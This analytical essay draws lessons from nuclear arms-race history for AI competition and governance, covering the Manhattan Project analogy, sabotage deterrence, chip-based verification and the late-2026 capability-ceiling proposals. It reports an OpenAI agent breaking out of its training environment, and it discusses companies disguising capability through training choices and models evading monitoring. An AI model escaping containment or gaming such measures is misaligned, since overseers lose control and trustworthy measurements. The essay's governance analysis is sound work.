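The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials give too much credit to control. He calls an outcome lucky if the people in charge did not bring it about, for instance because they did not know what was happening. Kennedy did not know about the torpedo on B-59, so his good judgment cannot explain why nobody fired it. Petrov is harder to classify, because his job was to judge whether a warning was real. A supporter of deterrence could say that the system worked because it included a sensible man, but another officer might have been on duty that night. Gavin (2020) is less alarmed, and argues in *How Dangerous* that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably in 1962.

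### What surviving 45 years proves

If nuclear war has a constant yearly chance p, the chance of avoiding war for 45 years is (1 − p)⁴⁵.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 45 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

The record of 45 years of peace is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but it hardly helps to distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. Someone who at first thought yearly risks of 0.1 and 2 percent equally likely would, after those 45 years, give the lower one a probability of only about 70 percent.

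The risk varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If it was one in three then and zero in every other year, the chance of reaching 1990 without war was 67 percent, almost the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. The absence of war therefore cannot show which pattern is closer to the truth, and the near misses are better evidence, despite the disputes about them.

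A subtler problem is that only survivors can examine the record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe*, make this point about physical disasters that would destroy the Earth. Observers always find that their planet has survived, however common such disasters are. The problem applies less strongly to nuclear war, which would probably have left some people alive to study it.

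### What it cost

The fullest account of American spending on nuclear weapons is *Atomic Audit* (1998), which Stephen Schwartz edited for the Brookings Institution. *Atomic Audit* found that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices, or $5.8 trillion with the expected costs of storing waste and cleaning up. The weapons took about 29 percent of all military spending in those years.

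Building the warheads took only about 7 percent of the larger total. More than half went to the aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems for delivering them, and much of the rest to defenses and command systems. Putting fewer warheads on the same missiles would therefore have saved little. To save much, a government had to give up bombers, missiles and submarines, which had the strongest defenders in the armed services and Congress.

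Nobody has produced a comparable figure for the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated in the 1980s that all Soviet military spending took about 15 to 17 percent of the country's output, against roughly 6 percent in the United States, and some Soviet officials later gave higher figures. The state set prices without much regard to cost, so even the Soviet government probably did not know what its missiles cost. The burden was heavier than the American one because the Soviet economy was much smaller.

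Making and testing the weapons also injured people. Fallout from the Bravo test of 1954 covered Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, and the Navy took about two days to evacuate the inhabitants. Many of the children later developed thyroid tumors. In the United States, government scientists estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, most of them treatable. The estimate ranged from 11,000 to 212,000 because nobody can tell which tumors came from fallout. Uranium miners, many of them Navajo, died of lung cancer after working in badly ventilated mines.

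Conditions were worse around the first Soviet plutonium plant, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. From 1949 to 1956 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River. About 28,000 people lived downstream, and many drank the water. In 1957 a waste tank exploded, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area without telling them why. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989.

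## What people infer from the case about races in AI

Nuclear weapons have become the most common comparison for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people use it to argue for opposite policies. Some want to repeat the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. Others fear another arms race and want to prevent one by drawing on nuclear treaties and inspections. Both groups mainly have in mind superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

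Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Most of the scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a single kind of weapon. Hatz thinks the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to know when a policy that worked for warheads would probably fail for software.

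### Gwern Branwen's parable

"A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs", by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, retells the history of nuclear weapons with the names removed. A new technology starts as a few clumsy devices that slow aircraft must carry to their targets. An early version kills hundreds of thousands of people, so nobody can doubt the danger. The technology improves over years, in plain view, until it threatens the whole world. Political leaders do little except speed up the race and hope that everyone survives.

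Branwen, answering people who expected political leaders to handle AI well, argued that leaders had mishandled the bomb and would probably mishandle AI too. The bomb should have been the easier case, he argued, because the physics was well established, eminent specialists vouched for it, and Hiroshima had shown what it could do. He considered AI harder to understand, more useful in civilian life and less likely to produce a clear warning in time.

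A reader objected in the comments that bombs require rare materials that governments can control, while AI is software that anyone can copy and perhaps run on ordinary computers. The reader also doubted that AI would need a project as large as the Manhattan Project, or that it would develop slowly enough for an arms race. Branwen replied that AI needs enormous computing power, which depends on chip factories that each cost more than the Manhattan Project. If AI turned out to be cheap, he added, a race would only be faster and more volatile. He conceded that the parable mattered little to anyone who expected AI to leap ahead too quickly for politicians to respond.

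Branwen has been right so far about computing power, since the leading companies train their models on huge numbers of specialized chips. His description of political leaders is less accurate. They sped up the nuclear arms race, but they also stopped testing in the atmosphere, gave up most missile defenses and eventually destroyed a class of missiles. The precedent is still discouraging, because most of these steps came after the arsenals were large enough to ruin both countries, and leaders often took them for other political reasons.

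### Racing against a rival who was not racing

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, draws a narrower lesson from two occasions when gifted and well-meaning people wrongly thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy. One was the missile gap, and the other was the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Belfield and the analyst Christian Ruhl explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program. His armaments minister and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

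In a separate essay, Belfield calls such projects "sprints". The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American economic output in its peak year, and he estimated that the same share for an AI project would be about $84 billion when he wrote. He worries that people who fear AI will one day campaign for a sprint because they think a reckless rival might otherwise build the technology first. If the rival is not sprinting, they will only have made a dangerous technology arrive sooner. He therefore wants solid evidence of a rival program first, for example from tracking chips, government budgets and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He also warns against secrecy, which helped sustain the belief in a missile gap.

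Ruhl replied that this was partly hindsight, since after Sputnik the Soviet Union did seem likely to dominate in rockets. Ruhl also argued that people who are unsure about a rival should consider how bad each possible mistake would be, and in 1942 one possible outcome was that only a murderous dictatorship would have the bomb. Belfield agreed that the scientists' choices were defensible at the time, but pointed out that learning the truth about Germany in 1944 and about Soviet missiles in 1961 did not stop either American program. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter.

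Belfield's point about stopping is stronger than his point about starting. Ruhl is right that uncertainty can justify a precaution, but that does not explain why people continue once the uncertainty is gone. The missile gap is a weaker example of a nonexistent race than the German bomb, because the Soviets did build the missiles, though later than Americans expected and partly in response to American missiles.

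Belfield's essay also discusses biological weapons. Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972, but the ban had no inspectors. Soviet officials assumed that the United States would cheat, and they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Rivals might also disbelieve an AI company or country that paused without letting anyone check. Bluffing is another danger. The Bulletin article cites the AI specialist Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be impossible.

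Supporters of a national AI project see the Manhattan Project as a model. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned the project's real lessons, which are talent and steady research funding, while the United States risks forgetting them. The project gave the United States the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but that lead did not make Stalin accept American terms, and it ended sooner than many officials had expected. A lead in AI might be more decisive if AI could speed up the research needed to extend it, though nobody knows how long such a lead would last.

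Belfield reminds scientists that they have the power to refuse, because neither sprint could have happened without them. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, is less hopeful about experts. According to Wilson, Cold War scientists advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers, and gained money and influence from both. The essay draws parallels with the AI debates of 2026, where an expert can sincerely warn about a technology and still depend on its development for a living.

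### International control and the threat of sabotage

Several scholars start from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Hatz reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The bomb was so shocking that people considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. AI might create a similar opening, which is a good reason to prepare ambitious plans in advance. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy damaged the American government's deliberations and the trust that cooperation required. They acknowledge that all this rests on a single case.

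Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues take the plan as a warning that a rival will reject any agreement that seems to lock in another country's lead. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In their view, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

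This warning is sound, but fairer terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. For AI, fair terms may matter less than whether a rival government wants superintelligence more than it fears someone else having it.

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on a later period of the nuclear arms race. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centers, and that this prospect should deter every country from trying. They think the threat already exists, because no great power could safely let a rival gain such an advantage.

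Deterrence by sabotage would be harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must find the project, judge correctly how far it has got, and be able to stop it. Data centers are also as exposed to attack as the first ICBMs were, so a country that feared sabotage might hide its computers or hurry to finish. A defender of sabotage as a deterrent could answer that large data centers are difficult to hide, and that even an uncertain threat might discourage a country from taking these risks.

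### Counting chips and finding hidden training

The 1972 limits on launchers worked because satellites could count silos. A trained AI model, however, is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief could copy without removing the original. Many proposals therefore focus on the chips that train the models, much as nuclear inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

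Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who support this approach, admit that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and that controls on chips may no longer help once someone releases the weights of a model trained on them. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic. He studied nuclear inspections and concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop verification methods before they need them.

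Counting chips would still not show what they were being used for, just as counting silos did not show how many warheads each missile carried. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of its Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to the Chinese publication Jiqizhixin (*Anthropic Makes Rare Disclosure of Loss Curves*, 2026). If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips could do 10²⁶ in about 12 days, and 10,000 chips in about four months. A company that used several hundred thousand chips to serve customers could fit in such a training run without any change obvious to outsiders.

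Training an AI model also leaves no equivalent of the fallout that revealed hydrogen bomb tests. Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, and the public learned how they compared with its products only when the company published the figures in December. The November model scored well above the best released model.

Even an inspector with access to a model has to work out what it can do. Researchers at METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, find that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

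### Companies, customers and loss of control

Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, while private companies lead AI development. In *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's Manhattan Project* (Caixin, 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that AI came from the same commercial logic as search engines and online advertising. He thinks that comparisons to Los Alamos make the present look more orderly than it is.

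Gibbons finds the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Unlike the harm from a launch, the harm from a model would depend on what other people did with it after its release.

Private ownership makes arms control easier in one way, because a government can regulate companies on its own territory but could never regulate a rival superpower. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than reaching international agreements, and should come first. But a government that fears a foreign rival may not want to restrain its own companies.

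Countries would give up more by limiting AI than by limiting nuclear weapons, because AI has civilian uses. A country that scraps a thousand warheads loses nothing its citizens use, while a limit on AI could delay medicines and lose companies customers even if no rival existed. In Richardson's equations, this civilian value would be a large constant term, which pushes each side to build regardless of what the other does. A treaty would also have to distinguish permitted AI systems from banned ones. Hickey, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue that inspectors will need technical ways to do this.

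The largest difference may be that AI could escape its owner's control, whereas a nuclear warhead can explode by accident but cannot pursue a goal. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its AI agents broke out of the closed environment in which it was being trained.

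This danger changes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a country scores 4 if it arms alone, 3 if neither country arms, 2 if both arm and 1 if only its rival arms. Suppose an AI race has a probability q of ending in an AI that nobody controls, whether one country races or both do, and that both countries then score −10.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − 11q |
| Race | 4 − 14q | 2 − 12q |

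If q is more than 1/14 (about 7 percent), a country prefers mutual restraint to winning the race. But if its rival races, the country still does better by racing too, because holding back would not remove the danger. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. The scores are arbitrary, but the result shows how people can build a technology they fear.

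Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, read a history of the atomic bomb to find the physicists' reasons for building it. He found them "eerily similar" to the arguments of today's AI developers, and concludes that someone will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible. The stag hunt comparison leaves more room for restraint, but only if both sides believe the risk is high. A government that put the risk, q, at 1 percent would still want to win the race. Hatz notes that there is no agreement about the risks of AI comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima.

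### The proposals of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common ceilings on AI capability. A company could pass a ceiling only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the ceilings could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the ceilings as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control. According to Constantin, the company argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. She points out that the company did not say where the first ceiling should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators.

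OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 8 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

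Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The table shows how much this can matter, using OpenAI models and Anthropic's capability scores. The figures appear in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and in *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed Limit Idea* (2026), from the Chinese site ifeng Tech.

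| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A ceiling based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. The 1972 limits on missile launchers similarly led both sides to put more warheads on each missile.

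Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but an outsider would need much more access to check them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

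An earlier assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how difficult this can be. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed information, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help competitors. Soviet leaders had also refused inspections to protect secrets, though they were hiding military weakness as well.

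The White House has taken a different approach. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

None of the three would yet give a rival government much reason to trust an agreement. OpenAI's proposed limit has no inspectors, and companies could abandon the voluntary White House accord. Anthropic's plan comes closest, because evaluators inside the company could compare its claims with its records. But they would be there by invitation and could not look for secret training at another company or in another country. The neutron detector used under the 1987 treaty eased a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy, because it did not reveal the design of the warheads. An AI agreement would need a comparable tool for data centers that could show whether a company had broken a training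 limit without exposing how it trains its models.
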